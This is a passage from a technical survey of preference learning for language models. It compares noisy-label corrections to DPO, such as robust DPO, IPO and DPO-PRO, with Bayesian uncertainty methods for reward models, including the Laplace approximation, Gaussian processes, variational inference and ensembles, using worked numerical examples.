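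A developer can reach the same answer more gently by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of recording a vote for A, which is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(d)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)$. The minimum of this flip likelihood loss is still at 90%, which is what matters for training. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the loss is biased, because its average value differs from that of the clean loss. The table compares the losses when the flip rate and the smoothing rate are both 0.2. "Pull" is how strongly one recorded vote pushes the score gap in its own direction.

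| Loss | Best-fitting rate when the record shows 74% | Pull of a vote with 90% predicted probability | Pull of a vote with 10% predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Conservative DPO | 64.4% | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Robust DPO | 90% | 0.43 | 1.23 |
| Flip likelihood | 90% | 0.07 | 0.21 |

A vote to which the model assigns a very low probability is probably a mistake. Such a vote has the most influence on training under robust DPO, but little under the flip likelihood.

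Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO on film reviews. They had GPT-2 Large complete reviews from their openings, used a sentiment classifier to supply the true preferences, and flipped 40% of the labels. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while plain DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The task is easy, and they kept only pairs with a noticeable gap in sentiment. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with no added flips, robust DPO raised Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

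Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) got more modest results in a harder test, reported in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They flipped labels at random and gave both corrected methods the true flip rate. Another reward model then compared each policy's answers with those of DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the flips did no harm.

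| Flip rate | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

At a flip rate of 10%, robust DPO recovered most of the loss. At 30% it recovered about a third, even with the exact flip rate, which developers never have. Conservative DPO did worse than no correction.

Smoothing did help in another study. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a small classifier on 500 labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more. On Anthropic's data, the classifier matched the original labels only about 60% of the time. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on these labels with plain DPO lost 63% of comparisons against the same model trained on the original labels. With a smoothing rate of 0.4, it lost only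 33%, but most of the avoided losses became ties, and its wins rose only from 17% to 25%. Smoothing seems to have worked mainly by stopping the model from changing too much.

### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the runaway gap to log-odds. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds that people choose the policy's answer over a comparison answer. Log-odds have no upper limit and rise steeply as the choice rate nears 100%. Raising the rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 89% to 99% adds 2.5.

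Identity preference optimization (IPO) maximises the choice rate itself, minus the usual penalty for drifting. Let $p(y\succ\mu)$ be the rate at which people choose answer $y$ over an answer drawn at random from $\mu$, the policy that produced the training data. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\mu)/\beta}$. Write $h$ for the change, from the reference policy to the trained one, in the log-odds of producing A instead of B. Then

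$$h=\frac{p(A\succ\mu)-p(B\succ\mu)}{\beta},$$

which cannot exceed $1/\beta$, even if people are unanimous. This derivation doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model.

Nobody has to estimate these rates separately. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that minimising a squared loss over the recorded pairs leads to the same policy. With $h$ measured from the winner to the loser, the usual form of the loss is

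$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

To get a soft version, weight the loss for an A win by $p$ and the loss for a B win by $1-p$. The weighted sum is smallest at

$$h=\frac{2p-1}{2\beta}.$$

The best gap is $0.5/\beta$ for a unanimous pair, $0.2/\beta$ for a 70% pair and zero for an even split. If $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy is equally likely to produce either answer, the trained policy would favour a 70% winner by about 7 to 1, compared with about 4,800 to 1 for DPO. (In practice developers tune $\beta$ separately for each method, because it weighs the penalty against a different goal.)

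In IPO, flipping votes at a uniform rate $\varepsilon$ multiplies every $2p-1$ by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $1-2\varepsilon$. In the worked example, the best gap falls from $0.4/\beta$ to $0.24/\beta$. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by testing the resulting policies can therefore cancel the average effect of uniform flips without knowing the flip rate.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for giving every pair the same target gap, which exaggerates the difference between near-equal answers and limits it when one answer is clearly better. The criticism is strongest when a model memorises one label per pair. If the model instead pools labels from similar pairs, the conflicting labels average out to the soft target.

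IPO's record with noisy labels is mixed. In the film-review test with 40% flips it scored 0.82, slightly below conservative DPO, perhaps because flips at that rate are equivalent to a fivefold increase in $\beta$. Galatolo and Beloucif describe IPO as the most robust method they tried. On Anthropic's data, IPO models trained on the classifier's labels won or tied 55% to 94% of comparisons with IPO models trained on the original labels, compared with 33% to 39% for DPO. On a second dataset, Nectar, however, IPO models trained on the classifier's labels won or tied only 14% to 50% of comparisons with IPO models trained on random labels. IPO can't be said to tolerate noise if it often does worse with informative labels than with random ones. Some of the smaller IPO models also produced degenerate text.

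### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

Uniform flips are convenient but implausible, since some pairs are much easier to misjudge than others. Xu and colleagues use the flip likelihood from the table above but give each pair its own flip rate,

$$\varepsilon_x=\sigma\big(\omega\cdot f(x)+\omega_0\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ lists features of the pair: the lengths of the answers, how predictable their text is to the policy, and their current scores. The weights $\omega$ and $\omega_0$ are learned from the data. Training starts with the flip model, then alternates between the flip model and the policy. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no effect on the policy, and a pair above 50% trains the policy to favor the recorded loser.

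To test this, the researchers used a random model of the same form to assign each pair a flip probability, and flipped the label if that probability exceeded 80%. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, a one-billion-parameter model trained with their method identified the better answer in 71% of clean test pairs, compared with 52% for plain DPO, 54% for conservative DPO and 48% for robust DPO. The differences in the generated text were smaller: their policy beat the starting model 70% of the time, and plain DPO's policy 64%. On a second dataset with clearer preferences, the win rates were 79% for their method and 27% for plain DPO.

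Those flips followed a sharp rule based on features like the ones in the model, which is close to a best case for the method, though the match was imperfect because the flip model used only the length features. With no added flips, the only noise was what UltraFeedback already contained, and the method improved accuracy from 68% to 73% but left the win rate at 67%.

The data alone can't determine a pair's flip rate. If 74% of the labels favor one response, a true preference of 74% with no flips fits as well as a true preference of 90% with 20% flips. Features can separate these two explanations only if the researcher has correctly guessed which features cause flips and how.

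The features are also the same whichever answer won, so the model can't represent annotators who favour the longer answer. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a different flip rate in each direction. If $\varepsilon_A$ is the probability that a vote meant for A becomes a vote for B, and $\varepsilon_B$ the reverse, the record shows A at a rate of

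$$(1-\varepsilon_A)\,p+\varepsilon_B\,(1-p).$$

Suppose people are evenly split between A and B, but a fifth of those who would prefer B choose A because it is longer. A then gets 60% of the recorded votes, and one vote in ten is wrong. If a developer learns that the overall flip rate is 10% and applies robust DPO, the estimated share preferring A rises to 62.5%, further from the true 50%.

### DPO-PRO

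Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, drop the assumption that mistakes follow a particular pattern. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft target $q$ and allows the true rate $p$ to lie anywhere in a range around it:

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho.$$

At each training step, DPO-PRO uses the rate within this range that makes the loss largest. This rate is always one end of the range, $q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, limited to between 0% and 100%. Training for the worst plausible data is called distributionally robust optimisation, and here it adds almost no computation.

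If the model currently favours A, the worst case is the low end of the range. The prediction therefore settles at whichever end is nearer to 50%, or at 50% if the range includes it. With $\rho=0.1$, a soft target of 70% leads to a prediction of about 56%, and a target of 60% leads to a prediction of 50%. Half the width of the range equals the standard error of a vote share from $1/\rho$ votes, so $\rho=0.1$ would suit a share based on ten votes.

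DPO-PRO protects against overconfidence but doesn't correct flipped labels. In the worked example, it lowers the recorded 74% to 60%, which is further from the true 90% than plain DPO's result. It also offers no protection when the soft target is 100%, because the range then has zero width. Three unanimous votes would therefore still make the gap grow without limit.

DPO-PRO's results on UltraFeedback are weak. Kim and colleagues took soft targets from a reward model and mixed in flipped preferences. Without flips, plain DPO won 43.8% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, while the versions of DPO-PRO won 40.3% to 43.2%. DPO-PRO also trailed at a flip rate of 30% and led only at 60%, by one or two percentage points. At 60%, the labels are wrong more often than right, so a method that learns less from them has an automatic advantage.

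The public health results are somewhat better. ARMMAN, a nonprofit, runs a phone programme for mothers and can make only a limited number of live calls each week. In the simulation, a language model turned instructions such as "prioritise young mothers" into a scoring rule for choosing 210 of 2,100 mothers. A chatbot compared each pair of candidate rules ten times to produce a vote share. The best version of DPO-PRO achieved 6% more than plain DPO, as measured by scoring rules that people had designed. But flipping 30% of the labels also improved plain DPO, by 4%. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise may prevent overfitting to labels that were already unreliable. Since randomly flipping labels can change the result by 4%, a 6% advantage is only modest evidence for the method.

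### Where soft targets come from

The most direct source of soft targets is a vote share. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the true preference rate as the share of people who prefer an answer, and a vote share estimates this rate if the annotators resemble the people the model will serve. With three annotators, the only possible targets are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. A developer can soften the 0% and 100% targets with a Bayesian model, which researchers have tried on image models.

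Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer an answer. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) argues that a slightly better answer should not count the same as a much better one. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(d-\Delta)$, where the offset $\Delta$ is larger for stronger preferences. The offset pushes the model toward a wider gap on strong pairs, but the loss has no minimum at any finite gap, so the target is still hard.

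Turning "slightly better" into a probability requires data on what people mean by it. In the small retest described in the previous section, people repeated their judgment 59% of the time for "slightly better" and 74% for "much better". If each repeat was an independent draw at the same rate, these figures correspond to soft targets of about 71% and 85%. These targets describe how consistent one person is, but they don't measure how many other people would agree, since someone can be certain of a preference that few others share.

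AI judges are the cheapest source of soft targets. Kim and colleagues list three ways to get a probability from one: ask it the same question many times and count the answers, ask it for a number, or read the probabilities it assigns to labels such as "1" and "2". Passing a reward model's score difference through the logistic function also gives a probability. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) skips the probability and uses a squared loss to train the policy's score gap to match the reward model's, much as IPO does with a fixed gap. Developers can also sharpen or flatten a soft target's effect, for example by geometric averaging.

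All of these assume that an AI judge is uncertain about the same pairs that divide people. Asking a judge ten times measures the randomness of its answers, but all ten can be wrong in the same way. Galatolo and Beloucif asked five models of up to 14 billion parameters to label pairs from Anthropic's data, and none matched the human labels more than 51% of the time. Current frontier models are far more capable, but that alone doesn't make their probabilities match how people's votes divide. The difference between AI and human labels also affects the experiments above, because UltraFeedback's original labels came from AI feedback. Flipping them at random tests how well a method handles random errors, but human errors may follow other patterns.

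### When the flip rate is unknown

These corrections depend on the flip rate, which developers rarely know. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that 5% to 20% covers most cases. If 74% of recorded labels favor one response, robust DPO estimates the true share at 80% for an assumed flip rate of 10%, 90% for 20% and 98% for 25%. For 30% it gives an impossible 110%, and the best gap becomes infinite.

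Annotators can disagree because they make mistakes or because their preferences differ. The experts who agreed on 71% of research reports could all share the same preferences and make mistakes 17% of the time, or they could make no mistakes and split 83% to 17% on every pair. Robust DPO with a flip rate of 17% would be right in the first case, but in the second it would treat the minority's real preferences as errors.

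Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation. On Anthropic's data they tried rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. Uniform flips in the held-out labels lower every model's expected accuracy without changing the order of the models, so cross-validation is a reasonable way to find the flip rate that ranks answers best. But accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can't show whether the right rate is 74% or 90%. Comparing predicted probabilities with the noisy labels would favour 74% by construction.

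Assuming flips that aren't there also makes estimates less accurate. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no flips, the relative error in estimating the true preferences was 0.16 for plain DPO and 0.45 for robust DPO.

Some newer methods try to identify which labels are suspect. Luo and colleagues give each comparison a weight from 1 (trusted) to 0 (reversed), and lower it only when the model's prediction contradicts the label. In their UltraFeedback test, with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the resulting policy beat one trained with DPO on clean labels 53% to 55% of the time. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates the probability that each label is flipped, did equally well.

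It is unclear whether these methods work by finding flipped labels. Both beat plain DPO, with 53% and 54%, even when the researchers flipped no labels. At most half of the labels that Luo and colleagues' method flagged were flipped, and by their measure *PLC-DPO* corrected flipped labels no more than the others. The *PLC-DPO* paper, however, reports better detection, with an average estimated flip probability of 47% for flipped labels and 20% for the rest. The gains may come partly from handling errors already in UltraFeedback, where 23% of the labels conflicted with an independent reward model's scores, or from gentler training in general.

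Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what one label per pair can reveal. Suppose we knew the true preference exactly, and any label was as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible guess about whether a particular label was flipped would still be wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

When people split 70 to 30 on a pair, 30% of votes go against the majority, and when they split 90 to 10, 10% do. Some of these votes may be mistakes and others honest minority preferences, but they look the same in the data.

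A developer can estimate the flip rate better by collecting votes on pairs where one answer is plainly correct, because nearly all dissenting votes on those pairs are mistakes. If 98% of annotators choose the correct answer, the flip rate on such pairs is about 2%. People probably make more mistakes on long or technical answers, so the developer would need to repeat the check at several levels of difficulty.

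## How is a probability distribution over preferences computed from choices?

The losses in the previous section give a single best estimate of the score difference for each pair, with no indication of whether it is based on ten votes or ten thousand. Bayesian inference instead gives a probability distribution over all possible score differences. The distribution is wide after a few votes and narrows as more arrive.

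### Bayes' rule for choices

The calculation starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over score differences before any votes. A common choice is the standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It implies a 95% chance that people choose A between 12% and 88% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed votes at each score difference. If seven of ten people choose A, the posterior for the score difference $d$ is

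$$p(d\mid\text{votes})\;\propto\; e^{-d^2/2}\,\sigma(d)^7\,\sigma(-d)^3.$$

To turn this product into probabilities, we divide it by the total area under its curve. That area has no standard formula, because a normal curve multiplied by logistic functions doesn't simplify.

A different prior avoids the problem for a single pair. If every choice rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, as in the first section's table of votes, the posterior is a Beta distribution, which has a simple formula. But in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in score between A and C equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so votes on the first two pairs are evidence about the third that separate Beta distributions ignore.

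With only one unknown, a computer can evaluate the curve at a grid of points and add up the results. For seven votes out of ten, this gives a mean difference of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.56. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses the same approach with several unknowns to calculate how an ideal assistant would learn a user's preferences about flights. It keeps the sum manageable by allowing only five values for each preference. Even so, four preferences would have 625 combinations and ten would have nearly ten million, so a grid can't be used for a network with billions of weights.

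The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. In the example it takes four steps:

1. Find the peak, where the slope of the log posterior, $7-10\,\sigma(d)-d$, is zero. This is at $d=0.58$.
2. Measure how sharply the log posterior bends there. The votes contribute $10\times0.64\times0.36=2.3$ and the prior contributes 1, for a total of 3.3.
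3. Take $1/\sqrt{3.3}=0.55$ as the standard deviation.
4. Average the choice rate $\sigma(d)$ over this normal distribution, which gives 63%.

The peak alone would predict 64%. Averaging lowers the prediction slightly because the logistic curve flattens, so differences above the peak raise the choice rate less than differences below it lower the rate. For three sets of votes, the table compares these results with those from maximum likelihood, which uses no prior.

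| Votes for A | Most probable difference | Standard deviation | Predicted choice rate | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 69% | 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 63% | 70% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 69% | 70% |

The prior stops three unanimous votes from pushing the score gap towards infinity, and by 100 votes it hardly matters. Developers who penalise large weights when they fit a reward model are finding the peak of a posterior of this kind, but not its width.

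The width represents uncertainty about the preference. The Bradley–Terry formula in the likelihood models choice noise. Under this formula, people would still split 64 to 36 even if we knew that the difference was exactly 0.58.

### Gaussian processes

The example covers one pair, but a useful model also has to make predictions about items that nobody has compared. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, did this by assuming that similar items have similar scores. A Gaussian process is a prior over all the scores at once. It makes the scores of any set of items jointly normal, with a correlation that depends on how alike the items are. For items described by lists of numbers $x$ and $x'$, a simple version sets it at

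$$K(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,\|x-x'\|^2\right),$$

where $\kappa$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance.

Uncertainty about a preference grows with distance from the data. Suppose two vibration settings, A and C, are similar enough that their scores have a correlation of 0.9. If A's score were known to be 1, the model would predict a score of 0.9 for C, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}=0.44$. For a setting unlike anything people have tried, the correlation is near zero and the standard deviation stays at its initial value of 1.

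Chu and Ghahramani use Thurstone's normal errors in place of Gumbel ones. They find the most probable scores by minimising a function that has only one minimum, apply the Laplace approximation, and predict the probability that a person chooses item $r$ over item $s$ as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_r-\mu_s}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+v}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the expected scores, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in each impression, and $v$ is the posterior variance of the score difference. The term $2\sigma^2$ represents choice noise, and $v$ represents uncertainty about the preference. The method sets $\sigma$ and $\kappa$ to the values that make all the recorded choices most probable.

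Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, so twice as many items take eight times as long. This is manageable when one person makes a few dozen choices. For example, Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian process to each participant's 40 comparisons of vibrations, which varied in only four settings. Computing time becomes a serious obstacle for preference datasets with hundreds of thousands of answers.

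The Laplace approximation can also be badly wrong because it is always symmetric. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, proved that with normal errors the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process. The skew arises because a choice of A over B nearly rules out large differences in B's favour but gives little information about how large A's lead might be.

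The skew is strongest when choice noise is low. Suppose the score difference has a standard normal prior, and the noise in each choice has a standard deviation of 0.01. In the vibration study, Zhang and colleagues assigned this noise level to choices a participant was very sure about, before adding a small allowance for other variation. After one choice of A, the posterior is almost exactly the right half of a normal curve. Its mean is 0.80, and A should win a repeat comparison more than 99% of the time. But the posterior's peak is at 0.04. The Laplace approximation is centred there with a standard deviation of 0.26, so it predicts that A will win only 56% of the time. In the ten-vote example, the noise is large compared with the prior, and the Laplace approximation is off by less than one percentage point.

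*A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) found visible errors in the Laplace approximation with 45 comparisons of 25 points. Expectation propagation, which tries to match the posterior's mean and variance instead of its peak, also missed the skew. Benavoli and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing samples from the exact posterior, though computation time still grows cubically. Recent methods still use the Laplace approximation, including *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) and *DT-PBO* (2025), which leaves the alternatives to future research.

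### The Laplace approximation in a reward model

A reward model based on a language model already has a good measure of similarity between answers. For each prompt and answer, the network produces an embedding $z$, a list of numbers that summarises the text. A final linear layer, or head, turns this embedding into a score $r=\theta^\top z$. If we hold the network fixed, only the head's weights $\theta$ are unknown. We give them a normal prior with variance $1/\lambda$, and the Laplace approximation works as it did for a single pair.

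In place of one number for the curvature, there is now a matrix, the Hessian:

$$H=\sum_{\text{pairs}} p(1-p)\,(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top+\lambda I.$$

Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, and $p$ is the model's predicted probability for the recorded choice. Each comparison adds information about the ways its two answers differ, and adds the most when the model predicts an even split. The uncertainty in an answer's score is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$. With a single weight, ten votes, and embeddings that differ by 1, the formula gives the 3.3 from the worked example.

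Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, compute the Hessian for only the last layer of their reward model. They give three reasons for not using the whole network. Its Hessian takes a full pass over a growing dataset to compute, the Hessian's size grows with the square of the number of weights, and the loss may not curve upward in every direction, in which case the Hessian doesn't define a normal distribution. Their reward model had 70 million parameters, so a full Hessian would have about 5 quadrillion entries. The last layer had about 512 parameters, so its Hessian had about 262,000 entries. They compute it after ordinary training, so training doesn't change.

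Other researchers apply the approximation to a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original network stays fixed. This covers some of the uncertainty about which features to extract from the text, as well as how to weight them. But for one layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 weights, and its Hessian has over four billion entries. Developers therefore have to simplify the Hessian, for example by ignoring correlations between layers.

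Some implementations also simplify the head's Hessian. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping the factor $p(1-p)$, which changes whenever the weights do, so keeping it would mean recomputing the entire sum after each update. Each comparison's term is then multiplied by 1 instead of by at most 0.25. In the ten-vote example, the curvature rises from 3.3 to 11 and the standard deviation falls from 0.55 to 0.30. *RewardUQ* multiplies its uncertainties by an adjustable constant, which can correct their overall size but not their relative sizes, because a near-certain comparison now counts as much as an evenly split one.

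Uncertainty about scores also differs from uncertainty about which answer is better. Suppose that two similar answers each have a score with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors in these scores have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2-1.8}\approx0.45$. *RewardUQ* bounds a choice rate by pairing the highest plausible score for one answer with the lowest for the other. This ignores the correlation and makes the range too wide for similar answers.

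These methods capture only the uncertainty about the preference that comes from the head or adapter. If the network's embedding doesn't distinguish a correct proof from a subtly wrong one, the two get nearly the same score and the model assigns little uncertainty to the difference.

### Variational inference and in-context reward models

Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. We choose a convenient family of distributions, such as all normal distributions, and look for the member $q$ that maximises

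$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\text{votes}\mid d)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

The first term favours score differences that explain the votes. The second, the KL divergence, penalises a $q$ that moves away from the prior or becomes much narrower. The best $q$ is also the member of the family closest to the true posterior, as measured by the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. For seven votes out of ten, the best normal distribution has a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.56, which match the exact values to two decimals. The method can still fail if no member of the family resembles the posterior. (VICE, a model of how people judge the similarity of objects, also relies on variational inference.)

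Large models usually add amortisation, which means training a network to output the parameters of $q$ directly from its input instead of solving a new optimisation problem for every case. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) use this in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* to infer a preference from a few examples in the prompt. Their reward model reads up to 64 sample choices, followed by a new pair of answers, and outputs a Beta distribution over the rate at which someone with the same preferences would choose A. The weights don't change, so the same model can serve people with different preferences.

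The model produces two numbers for each answer, a utility $u$ and a confidence score $s$. The mean of the Beta distribution follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and a second quantity, the concentration, sets how narrow the distribution is:

$$\mu=\sigma(u_A-u_B),\qquad \tau=\mathrm{softplus}(s_A)+\mathrm{softplus}(s_B)+1,$$

where $\mathrm{softplus}(s)=\log(1+e^s)$ keeps the concentration positive. Training uses the variational objective with a uniform prior, but multiplies the KL penalty by $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. More examples therefore permit a narrower distribution.

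Hong, Tang and Wang prove that for one recorded choice the best concentration is

$$\tau^*=2+\frac{N}{\lambda}.$$

They value this result because it keeps the concentration and the score gap finite. A drawback is that with eight examples and their selected value of $\lambda=0.1$, the concentration $\tau^*$ is 82, as if the model had been trained on 80 unanimous votes on the pair instead of one. Ordinary Bayesian updating corresponds to a penalty weight of 1, which would give a concentration of 3.

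The same calculation works when similar training pairs have conflicting labels. If people choose A at a rate $p$, the best distribution is a Beta with parameters $1+pN/\lambda$ and $1+(1-p)N/\lambda$, and its concentration is still $2+N/\lambda$. With a 70% rate and eight examples, its mean is 69.5% and its standard deviation is about five percentage points, whether the training data held ten such pairs or ten thousand. The target also doesn't widen when the examples in the prompt contradict each other.

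This is formally a distribution over the preference, separate from choice noise, but its width depends mostly on the number of examples and the developer's choice of $\lambda$. The mean is more informative because it depends on what the examples show.

### Reward models that predict their own variance

A reward model can also output a mean and a variance for each answer's score. The score is then a random draw from a normal distribution, and the model learns from recorded choices which answers should have a large variance. *RewardUQ* points out that this variance represents choice noise. The model uses a single fixed set of weights to predict how much people's judgments of an answer vary, so the variance doesn't measure the model's own uncertainty.

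If a poem divides readers, the correct variance for its score is still large after a million votes, even though more votes would not improve the estimate. Nothing in training makes the variance large for a type of answer absent from the training data, so the model can output a small variance where it has the least evidence. Representing uncertainty about the model's parameters requires a distribution over the weights that produce the mean and variance.

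Choices don't determine the predicted variance very well either. A score difference of 0.85 with no extra variance gives a choice rate of 70%, and so does a mean difference of 1.36 with a standard deviation of 2. Only the pattern across many related pairs can distinguish the two explanations.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, include both kinds of uncertainty in one model. They write the score as

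$$r(x,y)=\theta^\top\Phi,$$

where $\theta$ lists how strongly each of many factors is present in the answer, and $\Phi$ lists how much each factor counts across all answers. Both are random. The spread in $\theta$ stands for ambiguity in how people see a particular answer, which is choice noise, and the spread in $\Phi$ stands for the model's ignorance of what people value.

All the entries are zero or positive and have Gamma priors, which researchers often use to favour values near zero. An answer's score is thus a sum of a few active factors, none of which can cancel another. If a factor such as length helps explain only some of the choices, the prior on $\Phi$ pushes its weight towards zero. Duan and colleagues report that the correlation between score and length on a hard test set was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for theirs.

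The variational distributions for $\theta$ and $\Phi$ are Weibull distributions, which are also limited to positive values. A draw from a Weibull distribution is a smooth function of its two parameters, so the usual gradient methods can train the distributions. The language model reads the answer and outputs the Weibull parameters for $\theta$, while $\Phi$ has a single set of parameters for the whole dataset.

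The spread in $\Phi$ covers only the last step of the calculation, so the roles of the two distributions are less distinct in practice than in theory. The language model that produces $\theta$ has one fixed set of weights, so its spread, like a predicted variance, may be small even for unfamiliar answers. Duan and colleagues also multiply the KL penalty by an adjustable constant, which changes the width of both distributions.

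### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. This is the most common way to estimate uncertainty in reward models, because it needs no new mathematics. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, note that ensembles and dropout don't strictly come from Bayesian principles. An ensemble is Bayesian to the extent that its members resemble random draws from the posterior, which depends on how the developer makes them differ.

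In the ten-vote example, suppose every ensemble member fits one score difference to the same ten votes, seven of which favor one option, with the usual penalty for moving away from zero. This problem has one solution, so every member arrives at 0.58 and the ensemble's spread is zero. If each member instead starts from its own random draw from the prior and is penalized for moving away from that starting point, the members' estimates differ, but by too little. If each member also trains on ten votes drawn at random, with replacement, from the original ten, the spread is correct.

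| Method, for seven votes out of ten | Centre | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, computed on a grid | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Laplace approximation without the factor $p(1-p)$ | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Variational inference with a normal distribution | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble, same votes and same penalty | 0.58 | 0 |
| Ensemble, random starting points | 0.59 | 0.31 |
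| Ensemble, random starting points and resampled votes | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Random starting points alone work less well as votes accumulate. With 70 votes out of 100, they give a spread of about 0.045, when the correct spread is about 0.21. A posterior has to reflect both ignorance before the votes, which the starting points represent, and the chance that another group of people would have voted differently, which the resampling represents.

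Training a real network repeatedly on identical data can produce many different solutions, so ensemble members make different predictions about unfamiliar answers even without resampling. It is hard to predict how that variation compares with a true posterior.

*RewardUQ* describes two designs that take less compute than a set of complete reward models. One trains several small networks on top of a shared embedding, each with a penalty for moving away from its random starting weights. The other trains several low-rank adapters, which lets members differ in how they process the text. Both designs also need to keep the members' scores on a common scale, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its predictions. Suppose three members give a pair of answers scores of 1 and 0, 6 and 5, and −4 and −5. They agree on the difference, but the scores for the first answer have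 a standard deviation of 5. A penalty that keeps scores centred on zero prevents this spurious uncertainty.

Each additional ensemble member requires more compute, so developers often stop at five. Even if the members were perfect draws from the posterior, a standard deviation estimated from five of them would typically be off by about a third.

Monte Carlo dropout takes even less compute. Ordinary dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training. A developer scores the same answer several times with different units switched off, then uses the average as the score and the spread as the uncertainty. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the model is a policy trained with DPO, and dropout is applied just before its output layer.

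Researchers have interpreted dropout as variational inference, in which the random on-off patterns define the family of distributions over weights. This family is very restricted. Suppose one unit accounts for a whole score difference of 0.85, and dropout removes it 10% of the time and scales it up slightly otherwise to keep the average unchanged. The standard deviation is then 0.28 whether the estimate rests on ten votes or ten thousand. Training can reduce the standard deviation by spreading the difference over more units, and a developer can tune the dropout rate, but neither makes the spread shrink with more votes at the rate Bayes' rule requires. Zhou and Biyik cite earlier work that found the resulting approximations poor.

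Ensembles and dropout are both meant to estimate uncertainty about the preference. Each version of the model still uses the Bradley–Terry formula to account for choice noise.

### Updating after each choice

The methods so far fit all the data at once, which is wasteful when choices arrive one at a time and each new question depends on the updated posterior. Bayes' rule makes this refitting unnecessary because the posterior after one choice can serve as the prior for the next. Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF applies this to small neural reward models for robots and simulated control tasks. It uses an extended Kalman filter, which engineers developed to track moving objects from noisy measurements.

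The filter has to store a covariance matrix, which is too large for all of a network's weights. PreferenceEKF therefore confines its uncertainty to a few directions. It first trains the network briefly on a small set of comparisons, records the weights along the way, and extracts the main directions in which they moved. The weights are then

$$\theta=\theta_*+Az,$$

where $\theta_*$ holds the weights at the end of this warm-up, the columns of $A$ are the directions, and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers with a normal distribution. If no data are available for a warm-up, random directions also work.

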